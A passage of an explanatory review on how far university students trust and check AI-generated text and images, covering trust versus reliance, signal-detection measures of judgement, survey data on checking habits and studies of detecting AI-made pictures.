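# Students' trust in AI-generated text and images, and whether academic use leads to overreliance

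## What is calibrated trust, and what should it be calibrated to?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. Most students encounter it as a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites an annual British survey in which the share of undergraduates using AI in some way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, with 94% now using generative AI to support assessed work.

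Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Students have to judge how far to believe each answer, because a chatbot's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Those who trust it too much hand in errors, while those who trust it too little miss useful help. A student who lets the AI do the thinking may also learn little, even when every answer is correct.

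### Trust and reliance

Trust is the expectation that an AI will help when the outcome is uncertain and matters, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output, whatever one feels about it. This distinction owes much to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, which shapes their intention to use it or leave it alone, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to engage it, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

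People also rely on sources they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option available. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students considered teaching assistants more credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They went to AI instead, even though they thought it shallow and weak at mathematics, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. "Reliance" here also means going to AI for help, which does not require accepting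 whatever it produces; one participant liked AI partly because it allowed checking in private.

Studies of larger groups have found that people's trust in AI is only loosely related to their reliance on it. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with people's tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

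In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people's reliance on an AI changed while their average trust in it stayed almost the same. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, and half of them also saw highlighted words that explained the advice. After a wrong first answer, the people who saw explanations switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, against 29.6% for the others. Average trust in the AI was 4.40 on a seven-point scale with explanations and 4.45 without, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, starts from the same problem, that a trust score does not show whether a person relied on the AI at the right times.

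Confidence also affects reliance, but surveys of students can easily confuse two kinds. Academic self-efficacy is a student's belief that they can do the academic work, and AI self-efficacy is their belief that they can use AI tools well. One would expect the two to have opposite effects on reliance. A student who is confident in calculus has a reason to keep their own answer when the chatbot's differs, and Raees and Papangelis list this kind of self-efficacy among the reasons people don't use AI advice. Confidence in prompting, however, gives a student a reason to think the output is good.

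AI literacy, a separate concept, means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and evaluate them. In practice, measures of it can overlap with measures of AI self-efficacy. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) measured programming self-efficacy and AI literacy on separate scales in 50 undergraduates on computing courses. But the students rated their own literacy, and part of the scale covered their ability to prompt AI tools effectively, which makes it close to a measure of AI self-efficacy. A test of their knowledge of AI might have ranked the same students quite differently.

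### From misuse to appropriate reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two human factors researchers, classified the mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on a machine so much that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. It includes automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, and they say frequent false alarms commonly cause it.

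Lee and See adopted the terms "misuse" and "disuse" and asked how trust contributes to each failure. Their cases of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their case of disuse is a paper mill where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

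They add two refinements that are important for a tool as general as a chatbot. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A student's trust has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A student who lets a chatbot correct commas but not supply page references has trust with high functional specificity. A student who answers a survey question with "I trust ChatGPT" is reporting trust with almost no functional specificity.

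Lee and See argue that there are three kinds of information about a machine: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Students probably go mostly by performance, but they know only about the errors that they or their teachers caught. A student who never notices a mistake will see a perfect record, and trust based on that record will be too high.

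Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't tell a student whether to accept a particular answer. If she knows that a chatbot gets 80% of questions right and trusts it exactly that much, she still doesn't know whether its answer to question seven is right. Later researchers therefore shifted their focus from general trust to individual decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives one common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong, but notes that the literature had not settled on a definition. It adds that attempts to achieve appropriate reliance by having the AI explain its output have mostly been disappointing.

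### Four outcomes

Output is right or wrong, and the student accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Measuring overreliance and underreliance requires knowing which AI outputs are wrong. The usual method is a staged-error experiment, in which researchers know in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong and can therefore score every acceptance. Pitts and colleagues gave students 14 Python problems, with a chatbot that made sound recommendations on eight and deliberately flawed ones on six. The overreliance rate is the share of flawed recommendations that a student followed, and the underreliance rate is the share of sound recommendations that the student rejected. The appropriate-reliance rate is the share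 of all 14 recommendations that the student correctly followed or rejected.

That last rate depends on the mix of correct and incorrect recommendations the researchers chose. A student who followed every recommendation without checking would score 8 out of 14, or 57%. If the chatbot had been right on 12 of the 14 problems, the same student would have scored 86%.

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance more narrowly. They ask for a person's own answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer, scoring only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. They count overreliance only when someone gives up a correct answer after seeing wrong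 advice. They reasonably exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same final answer anyway.

For coursework, the broader count seems better. A student who has no idea of the answer and copies a wrong one from a chatbot has still accepted wrong output, and loses the same marks as a student who gave up a correct answer for it, and many students open the chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Neither count works cleanly for open-ended writing, which has no answer key. Some authors also call heavy use of AI "overreliance" whether or not the output was wrong.

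### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Two students who each accept half of a chatbot's wrong answers have the same overreliance rate, but they can need different help. If the first also accepts half of the right answers, he does no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the second accepts 90% of the right answers, she can tell them apart fairly well but tends to accept an answer when she is unsure.

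Signal detection theory separates the two things. It grew up in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint or uncertain stimuli, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) cites Green and Swets's book of 1966 as a founding text. Let H be the share of right output that a student accepts, and F the share of wrong output that the student accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

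The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), measures how well the student tells right output from wrong. It is 0 for the coin-tosser and 1.28 for the second student. The acceptance threshold, c, measures how readily the student accepts output, whether right or wrong. It is negative when the student accepts readily and positive when the student is reluctant. The coin-tosser's c is 0 and the second student's is −0.64.

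The formulas don't work for a student who accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, makes the usual correction by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. With this correction, a student who followed all eight sound and all six flawed recommendations in the Python study would have a d′ of about 0.13 and a c of about −1.5, indicating almost no discrimination and a very low bar for accepting advice.

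*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to AI advice in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on matters such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews, though none on coursework. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and were too reluctant to take either. These datasets don't fit the popular view that people accept whatever AI produces, at least where people had already formed a view of their own.

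Measuring acceptance of right advice separately from rejection of wrong advice also helps avoid mistaking greater agreement for better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and improved the overall measure of appropriate reliance. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants may therefore have become slightly more willing to accept any advice, which helps when most advice is right, and there is no evidence that they became better at judging it.

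### A hundred questions

To see how much discrimination and threshold affect a student's marks, suppose she has 100 questions to answer. The AI gets 80 of them right. On her own, she would get 60% right, both on the questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Whenever she rejects the AI's answer, she uses her own.

If she accepts everything, she scores 80. Suppose instead that she accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. She keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and replaces the other 8 with her own, of which 4.8 are right on average. She also replaces 10 of the 20 wrong answers and gets 6 of those right on average. Her total is 82.8. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for this kind of result, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

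If the student becomes warier and accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, she catches more errors than before. But her score drops to 78.8, which is lower than if she had accepted everything.

This happens because rejecting a wrong answer gains her 0.6 of a mark on average, the chance that her own answer is right, while rejecting a right answer loses her 0.4. There are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so she must be about 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one before she scores higher than she would by accepting every answer. The student who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For the student who accepts 70% and 30%, the ratio is only 2.3.

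If the AI gets 97 of 100 questions right, a student who accepts every answer scores 97. The student who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones scores 94, so the same skill as before now loses her three marks. To break even, she would have to be nearly 22 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

| Student | d′ | c | Score, AI 80% right | Score, AI 97% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
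| Works alone | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| Accepts everything | – | – | 80 | 97 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 50% of wrong | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| Accepts 74% of right, 26% of wrong | 1.28 | 0 | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| Accepts 70% of right, 30% of wrong | 1.05 | 0 | 78.8 | 86.6 |

The student who accepts 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones discriminates exactly as well as the one who accepts 90% and 50%. But her threshold for accepting an answer is higher, so she loses more than two marks with the weaker AI and almost six with the stronger. General distrust can be mistaken for critical thinking when it may simply lower a student's marks.

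If a student has a d′ of 1.28 and the AI is right 97% of the time, she maximises her score by accepting 99.9% of the right answers and 96% of the wrong ones. By the definition above, she overrelies on almost every wrong answer, yet this is sensible if her aim is marks on these questions. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the general point that people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones may still raise their expected accuracy by following more of them blindly. Schemmer and colleagues cite an older, similar argument that a person who is right half the time should always defer to automation that is right 99% of the time. They agree when the errors are random and nothing distinguishes them, but a person who learns a pattern in the errors can do better than by always deferring.

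Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that the student does as well on questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. Berger and colleagues took cases in which one person and the AI disagreed, and checked the answers of a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Questions the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so students gain less from rejecting its wrong answers than they do in the example.

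The second assumption is that a student who doubts an answer can only fall back on her own opinion. If she can instead look it up in a textbook that leads her to the right answer 95% of the time, she will usually recover a right answer she rejected. The student who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones then scores about 97.9 with the stronger AI, ahead of the student who accepts everything. Doubting a good AI therefore still works if the student checks the answer rather than guessing, though the example doesn't count the time that checking takes.

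### How reliable are current models?

If trust should follow reliability, students need to know how reliable AI is, and a single number cannot describe that. The most useful recent evidence concerns consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout.

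The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat of every variant in a task family, their average fell to 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further. Among twelve models whose results Kelly and colleagues chart, the lowest score on this strict test was 18.6%, although all twelve succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the families. A student who has seen a chatbot solve a type of problem should therefore be less certain that it will solve the next one than that it is able to.

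These figures don't show how often models make mistakes in coursework. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the test harder for models than everyday questions of the same kind. But the tasks require none of the specialist knowledge that much university work does. They cover things like logic, arithmetic, perception and following instructions, and don't measure the failures lecturers complain of most, which are false factual claims in essays and plausible citations to works that don't exist. A model that counts correctly 97% of the time may cite correctly more or less often than that, so trust in its citations needs separate evidence.

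The unevenness does carry over. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Students should therefore be warier when they ask a current model to read values off a graph than when they ask it to manipulate the underlying equation. This is an example of Lee and See's functional specificity, and it is more useful than any general attitude of trust or doubt. Errors in AI-generated images are a separate issue. Trust should also depend on the length of the task. If errors are independent, a system that answers 97% of questions correctly will get all 20 questions in a set right only 54% of the time.

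High reliability makes the remaining errors harder to catch. The student described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she rejects 18 answers in 100, and 10 of those are wrong. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, she rejects about 11, and only 1.5 of those are wrong. Her judgement is just as good, but wrong answers are now so rare that nearly seven in eight of her rejections are false alarms.

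Parasuraman and Riley observed that people stop attending to machine alarms that keep going off for no reason, and there is little reason to expect them to treat their own doubts differently. Checking also finds fewer errors when the AI is more reliable. A student who checks every answer finds an error about once in five checks with the weaker AI and once in 33 with the stronger. She also gets less practice at spotting errors, with about three examples in 100 answers instead of 20. Parasuraman and Riley do list reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how people monitor automation. The rest of this argument relies on arithmetic and analogy, and an experiment with students might find a smaller effect than the arithmetic suggests, particularly if the remaining errors cluster where students know to look.

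### Right answers and lost learning

The harm discussed so far is accepting wrong output. Students can also lose the learning that the work was supposed to produce, even when the output is flawless. This can happen through cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Much offloading is harmless, such as having software format a bibliography, but it does damage when students hand over the work they were meant to learn from.

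The table of four outcomes leaves this out. A student who pastes in a correct proof has accepted correct output, which counts as appropriate reliance even if she could not reproduce a line of it. In the hundred-question example, the student who accepts every answer from the stronger AI scores 97, but she may still get only 60% on her own, as she would have to in an exam without a chatbot.

There is experimental evidence that students' marks can improve without a matching gain in learning. Hossain and Nawmi describe a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which students who wrote with AI help improved their essays more than the comparison groups did. However, they showed no advantage in what they knew afterwards or in applying it elsewhere, and they did less of the planning and evaluating that writers normally do. Fan and colleagues call this "metacognitive laziness". Because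 the essays were better, counting the errors students accepted from the AI would have given little cause for concern.

AI dependence is distinct from both harms and should not be used as a proxy for either. It means that students report habitually turning to AI and finding it hard to work without it. A student who reports this may still check every answer, while a student who feels no dependence and uses a chatbot once a term may copy a false claim from it.

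Better calibrated trust helps students avoid accepting AI errors, but it does much less to prevent lost learning. It may even make that loss worse, because as the AI becomes more reliable, students have better grounds for accepting its answers and less incentive to work anything out themselves. Researchers need only an answer key to show that students accepted errors, but to show that students failed to learn, they have to test them later without the AI.

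## How much do students say they trust AI text, and do they check it?

Surveys of several thousand students have found that students use AI constantly and many doubt its accuracy, yet fewer than half say they regularly check what it gives them. These findings look contradictory partly because finding AI useful, thinking it accurate and checking its answers are treated as the same thing. A student can find a chatbot useful, doubt its accuracy and still not check its answers.

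### Errors met and checks made

The clearest figures on checking come from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which Opinium polled 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April 2026. Opinium asked the 899 who use AI how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking at original sources. Of these, 15% said they always check, 28% usually, 37% sometimes, 15% rarely and 4% never. In total, 43% check at least usually and 19% rarely or never do, compared with 44% and 25% of workers who use AI.

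How bad this looks depends on which students are counted as not checking. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The figure for the King's students is 84% rather than 25% if it includes everyone who doesn't always check, since they have presumably used some output unchecked. "Sometimes" can also describe a sensible habit, such as checking every page reference but no commas, though a student who checks at random would give the same answer.

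The King's students were also asked whether AI had ever produced "work or content you used" with any of six problems, and 85% reported at least one. Times Higher Education described these problems as errors in *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), but they include bland writing and the wrong tone. Factual errors were reported by 37% of students, and invented sources, quotes or statistics by 31%. Depending on how far those groups overlap, between 37% and 68% reported at least one of these two kinds of false content.

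The corresponding figure from China is 57%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026), in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* ("Over 90% of students surveyed treat AI as an all-round study companion"), reported 1,032 responses to a questionnaire by the newspaper *China Youth Daily*. The 57% chose an option that covered wrong answers and outdated material that misled their learning. That option is broader than the British wording, so the figures don't show that Chinese students meet more errors. Both surveys also count only errors that students noticed.

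In the same Chinese survey, 49% said they habitually turn to AI when they have a problem and are reluctant to work it out themselves. They were reporting dependence on AI, which is little evidence of how much they trust it.

### How far students believe it

*Widely used but barely trusted* (Cabrera and Neville, *Perspectives: Policy and Practice in Higher Education*) reports a survey of 132 undergraduates at six UK universities in early 2024. Fewer than 25% considered the output of AI chatbots reliable, yet nearly every group of students expected to keep using it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is mainly evidence of how students judged the chatbots of 2024. Those judgments may have been quite accurate.

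More recent British figures suggest that fewer students are put off AI by its errors. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Asked what makes them less likely to use AI for their studies, 35% chose false results or hallucinations (plausible inventions by a chatbot), down from 51% a year earlier. Other worries faded too. The share deterred by fear of being accused of cheating fell from 53% to 42%, and the share deterred by universities banning or discouraging AI fell from 31% to 21%. More accurate models can't explain those two changes. Students seem to have become harder to put off in general, and greater trust in the output may be only part of the reason.

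*Students' Trust in AI and Their Verification Strategies* (2025) covers 132 engineering and social science students at Camilo José Cela University in Madrid. About 80% used AI frequently or very frequently to support their learning, and the paper reports a general lack of trust. The evidence is weaker here because the trust questions were about Microsoft Copilot, the assistant the university provides, and 56% of the students didn't use it.

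The answers don't amount to distrust either. Students rated how often Copilot was "likely to provide inadequate responses for my learning". About 30% chose "frequently" or "very frequently", and 48% chose "occasionally". The paper combines these groups and reports that 77% saw Copilot as potentially unreliable. But "occasionally" is a fair description of any chatbot, and an answer of "never" would be more worrying. Over half of the same students also expected Copilot to help them avoid errors frequently or very frequently.

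Indonesian students may be more trusting. *University Students' Trust in AI* (Abuzar, Mahmudulhassan and Muthoifin, 2025) surveyed 328 students at 18 universities, whose average score on a trust-in-technology scale was 3.89. The abstract doesn't give the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 5, 3.89 is well above the midpoint, but on a scale of 1 to 7, it is slightly below.

Even if we knew the range, the score wouldn't show whether students trust AI too much or too little. Suppose two classes both average 3.89 out of 5. One uses a chatbot that answers 97% of its questions correctly, and the other uses one that answers 60% correctly. The first class may trust its chatbot too little and the second too much. An average can also result from opposite mistakes, if half a class believes everything and the other half believes nothing. To tell whether students' trust is well calibrated, researchers would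 need to know the tool's accuracy on the students' own tasks, which an attitude questionnaire doesn't measure. Trust could even rise every year while calibration got worse, if the models were improving faster than students noticed.

Comparing averages between surveys is also risky because researchers define and measure trust in very different ways. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports this finding from reviews of conversational AI.

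### Why students use what they say they doubt

Students may find AI useful without trusting what it says. In *Learners Do Not Trust GenAI, but They Find It Useful Anyway* (Farhan and Eaton, 2026), 24 of 35 students gave accuracy as a reason to be wary of AI, while 33 described its appeal as a quick and versatile aid. The students had all taken a first-year writing course at the University of Toronto Mississauga and were interviewed between August 2023 and January 2024. One praised AI's instant feedback: "That is more reliable to me than going to a study group." Here "reliable" means that the chatbot always answers, so some students asked in a survey whether AI is reliable may answer about availability instead of accuracy.

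A much larger study found the same split in students' views of AI feedback on coursework. Henderson and colleagues (2025) studied 6,960 students at four Australian universities, according to Student Voice's *Students use generative AI for feedback but trust teachers more*. Claire Labs' *Comparing GenAI and teacher feedback* summarizes the study as finding that students valued AI feedback because it was quick, plentiful, easy to understand and less risky than approaching a teacher. They still worried about its reliability and its grasp of their subject.

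This explanation works for some uses, such as asking for ten essay ideas and throwing away nine, where the student loses nothing if most of the ideas are bad. But it works poorly for the most common use in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, having AI explain concepts, which about six in ten undergraduates had done while preparing assessed work. A false explanation misleads the student, and a student who needs a concept explained is poorly placed to notice the error. Also, 47% said that improving the quality of their work made them more likely to use AI, slightly more than the 45% who said saving time. It is hard to expect AI to improve your work without believing much of what it produces.

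Trust varies by task, which better explains much of the gap. At Duke University in the United States, Kalir and Chernik (2025) found that 75% of students thought AI often gave inaccurate answers, yet 73% thought it trustworthy for paraphrasing or summarising. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% held both views, which are compatible. Only 57% trusted it to give feedback on writing assignments. The Toronto students were likewise most confident in AI for small tasks such as checking grammar or condensing a paragraph. Abuzar and colleagues found that confidence fell when tasks called for nuanced human judgement.

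Students' views also vary by subject. About 42% of Stephenson and Armstrong's respondents agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of those in the arts and humanities did. A general question about trust averages over these differences. Students may answer it with the chatbot's worst failures in mind and then use the chatbot mainly where they think it does well. That would be reasonable, but relying on it for summaries is riskier than it looks, because a student who hasn't read the original can't see what the summary left out.

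Some students may also give the answer they think is wanted. Universities recommend doubting AI and checking its output, and 42% of British undergraduates say the risk of being accused of cheating makes them less likely to use it. Farhan and Eaton acknowledge that their participants may not have fully disclosed their AI use, because the university's rules at the time were inconsistent and sometimes strict.

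The Madrid survey suggests that students' answers depend on how a question is asked. When asked how often they check that an AI solution matches the methods taught in the course, 85% said frequently or very frequently. But when students had to describe in their own words how they verify AI's results, at most 32% mentioned comparing them with anything from class. The study attributes the difference to context, since the first question was about exercises and the second about AI use in general. That is probably part of the reason, but it is also easier to agree with a good habit when the question describes it than to think of it unprompted.

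Still, a wish to please can't explain all the answers. Nearly half the students in the Chinese survey admitted to an unflattering habit, and nearly a fifth of the King's students admitted that they rarely or never check. If the bias is large, students check even less often than the 43% suggests.

The remaining explanation is that checking takes time, which would explain why students skip checks but not why they use AI so heavily. In the Chinese survey, 66% named saving time as a benefit of AI, and every check uses up some of the time saved. Checks also find fewer errors as models improve. If each check takes ten minutes and the AI is right 97% of the time, a student spends about five and a half hours checking for each error found.

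Students may also have learned that errors rarely have serious consequences. In the King's survey, 55% said the problems they had met caused a minor inconvenience at most, while 9% reported a serious problem. In Madrid, 73% said their professors had rarely or never detected errors or deficiencies in projects done with AI. The professors could have missed the errors, or there could have been few to find. Either way, students see little penalty for not checking. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the Madrid questionnaire covered how students check and had no question about why some don't.

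### What students do when they check

Frequent checking helps less if the checks can't expose errors. A check is independent when the cause of the chatbot's error is unlikely to affect the check too. The Madrid survey has the most detailed evidence on checking methods because it let students describe them freely instead of ticking boxes. The 132 students mentioned 212 methods, counting "no verification" as a method. The shares below assume that no student counts twice under the same method.

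| Method | Mentions | Share of students | Could it repeat the AI's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 75 | 57% | Sometimes |
| The same AI again, or another one | 55 | 42% | Often |
| Class exercises or assignments | 22 | 17% | Rarely |
| Own knowledge | 21 | 16% | Yes, if the student shares the misconception |
| Lecture notes, lessons or the teacher | 20 | 15% | Rarely |
| No verification | 9 | 7% | – |
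| Academic databases | 7 | 5% | Rarely |
| Other | 3 | 2% | – |

The study exaggerates when it concludes that over three quarters of students verify AI output inadequately. Its figure of 76.9% is a share of mentions, not of students, and it includes the three unclassified answers. A student who searches the web and then consults lecture notes adds one inadequate mention and one adequate one. The data indicate that between 17% and 37% of students named class materials or academic databases, which is still low enough to be worrying.

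Asking another chatbot is the method most likely to give false comfort. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will repeat 4 of the first one's 20 errors, and comparing their answers will expose the other 16. But chatbots learn from much of the same text and tend to make mistakes on the same questions. If the second repeats 12 of the 20 errors, comparing answers exposes only 8. Some Madrid students put the same question to the same chatbot several times. This catches errors that current models make on some tries but not others, but it can't catch errors the model makes every time.

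A web search is a more independent check if it leads to a page somebody wrote without AI. Students can no longer safely assume it will, because search engines now offer their own AI answers. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 36% of undergraduates had used AI to search the internet while preparing assessed work. A student who checks a claim this way may be asking a second chatbot without thinking of it as one.

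Following up the chatbot's references can be a good way to check its text. In Madrid, 63% of students said they frequently or very frequently ask for the references and consult them. One of the Toronto students noticed that AI made up sources when it couldn't find any, so students have to open the references for the check to work. Opening a source shows whether it exists and supports the claim, but not what other sources say, since the chatbot chose which one to cite.

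Course materials are independent of the chatbot but cover fewer topics. In interviews accompanying the Chinese survey, one student noticed that AI's definitions of two kinds of function word in classical Chinese differed from the textbook's, and realized that it had confused them. Another copied AI-written code for an assignment and found that the results didn't match the measured data at all. Measured data is a highly independent check, and comparing the results with it took very little effort in that case.

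Checking that an AI answer matches the course's methods is a weaker test of correctness than it sounds. When AI offers a valid solution that differs from what the class learned, 63% of the Madrid students ask it to redo the problem using the method they were taught. The new answer will look right to a lecturer but may still contain an error.

Students can also revise AI text without checking it. In the Chinese survey, 27% have AI write a first draft and then revise it heavily, while about 11% use its text with few changes or none. Heavy revision takes work and may teach the student something, but rewording a sentence doesn't correct a false date in it. To catch the error, the student has to consult something other than the draft, and 8% of British undergraduates say they mostly use AI and rarely open a traditional source.

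## How do students judge AI-generated images?

Images are harder to check than text. A student who doubts a date can look it up, but a diagram of the heart can have dozens of errors, few of them in words. Three judgements about an image are also easy to confuse: whether it looks good, whether AI made it, and whether it shows its subject correctly.

What students need to judge about an image depends on how they use it. A picture on a title slide only has to look good. If a history student uses a photograph found online as evidence, it matters a great deal whether AI made it. A student revising anatomy needs a correct diagram, whether or not AI drew it.

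### Fifteen students and ten prompts

*Understanding Students' Acceptance, Trust, and Attitudes towards AI-generated Images for Educational Purposes* (Pyae, 2024) reports a laboratory study of 15 undergraduates in software engineering and information technology. Each spent about half an hour making images in ChatGPT from ten set prompts, on subjects such as a futuristic city, a traditional Thai dance and a family of pandas in a bamboo forest. The students wrote down what they thought of the images, then completed three questionnaires and an interview.

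The students were confident in their ability to use the tools, averaging 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 on two items, and saw little need for a specialist's help (1.6). Their average ratings on six trust items were between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 5. On an attitude scale with a maximum of 6, they rated the value of learning about AI images at 4.7, but averaged only 3.9 and 3.6 on two items about whether the images would help their academic performance.

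Pyae calls this "moderate to high" trust, which slightly overstates the result. With only 15 students, the average of 3.3 for overall trust has a margin of error of about 0.4, so it could be neutral. The average ratings for consistency and reliability, both 3.7, are more clearly positive.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Students called the images beautiful and colourful, and one rated 95% of them as good quality. But they complained that people looked artificial, with bodies like paintings, and that words inside the images were misspelt or illegible. They also considered AI unsuitable for accurate technical diagrams. They trusted it for presentations and design drafts but not for precise work, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. Before the study, ten of the 15 had used AI images in presentations and none had used them in a thesis. Those answers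 are a little uncertain, because 60% named Google Images, which is mainly a search engine for existing pictures, as one of their tools. Some students may therefore have counted any image they found online.

The study doesn't show overreliance. Most of the prompts, such as one for a futuristic city, had no real subject to check the image against. An image of Thai dancers could have shown the wrong costumes, but the paper reports no accuracy scores, even though Pyae asked the students to consider accuracy. The students also didn't have to decide whether to use an inaccurate image. Their confidence was measured as AI self-efficacy, which doesn't measure how well they know the subject of a picture. Pyae also gives only averages, so we can't tell whether the most confident students were the most trusting. High confidence alongside fairly high trust is a good reason to test for overreliance in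 an experiment that puts deliberate errors in diagrams.

### Telling AI images from photographs

Researchers have mostly tested the ability to detect AI-generated images on adults in general, with students among the younger participants. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults to classify 20 portraits each as real or AI-generated, and participants got 85.2% right on average. The AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that people in their twenties got 88.5% right.

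Other tests have found much lower scores. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, half of them AI-made. Participants classified 63.7% correctly, and the 31 aged 18 to 24 did only slightly better, at 65%. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people scored 54% on images chosen to be difficult, barely better than guessing. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised most real photographs but missed many AI images.

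The table separates the two kinds of error where the figures allow it. Here d′ measures how well people tell AI images from photographs.

| Test | Images | AI images called AI | Photographs called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| Högemann and colleagues | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | 68% | 59% | 0.7 |
| *Bridging the Gap* | Everyday scenarios | 58% | 80% | 1.1 |
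| *Bridging the Gap* | Special scenarios | 40% | 79% | 0.6 |

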